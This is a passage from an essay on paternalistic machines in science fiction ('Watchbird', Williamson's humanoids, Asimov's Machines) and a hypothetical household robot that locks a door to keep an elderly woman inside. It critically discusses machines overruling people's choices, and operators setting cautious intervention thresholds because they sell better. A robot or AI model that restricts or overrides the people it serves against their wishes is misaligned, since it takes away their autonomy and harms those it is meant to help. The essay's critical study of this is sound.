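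Banks's idea suggests that the robot at the front door could open it and go with her. It could carry a warmer coat, ring her daughter on the way, and hold her back only if she stepped in front of a car. If she was lucid, she would reach the heated waiting room, and if she was deluded, she would have help beside her in the frost. She might still resent the unwanted company, and an ordinary household robot would probably fall over on an icy path. But an escort restricts her much less than a locked door does, so a company that sells robots able to hold doors shut should have to explain why they can't accompany someone outside.

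### What a story can prove

A single invented case can refute a general claim if the case is possible. "Bad Medicine" refutes the claim that a treatment is safe as long as the patient may stop it at any time. Martians don't exist, but the failure requires only that a treatment can change what the patient wants. "Watchbird" is also a fair test of the engineers' definition. Anyone who had tried the definition on a surgeon before building the machines would have found the fault.

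Stories can't show how often such failures would happen, because that depends on error rates, which an author sets to suit the plot. Sheckley makes almost everything the watchbirds learn harmful, while Asimov makes the Machines' judgements sound. Published stories are also a biased sample, because minor interventions, such as a robot holding a door for two minutes until someone's daughter answers the telephone, give a writer little material.

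An author also decides what the machines want. The humanoids sincerely want to help and have no commercial motive. A real operator might keep a door shut to avoid a lawsuit, or lower the threshold for intervening because a cautious product sells better. Most of these stories are a poor guide to such motives. The watchbird manufacturers are an exception, since they take credit at first and deny responsibility when people start dying.

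Fiction shows better than statistics what it is like to be overruled by a machine. A table of false positives can record that a program wrongly judged a man to be ill, but not why Underhill, who is sane, sits in a car and swears that everything is wonderful. He is afraid, and the humanoids' records would leave out that harm because they would list him as happy.

Readers sympathise with Sledge partly because Williamson has told them that he did build the humanoids. A nurse who met him in hospital would see a sick old man who claimed to have invented every humanoid in the galaxy and spent decades running from them. The explanation about the tumour would sound much more likely. The robot at the front door is in the nurse's position, and has to find out for itself whether anyone is waiting at the station.
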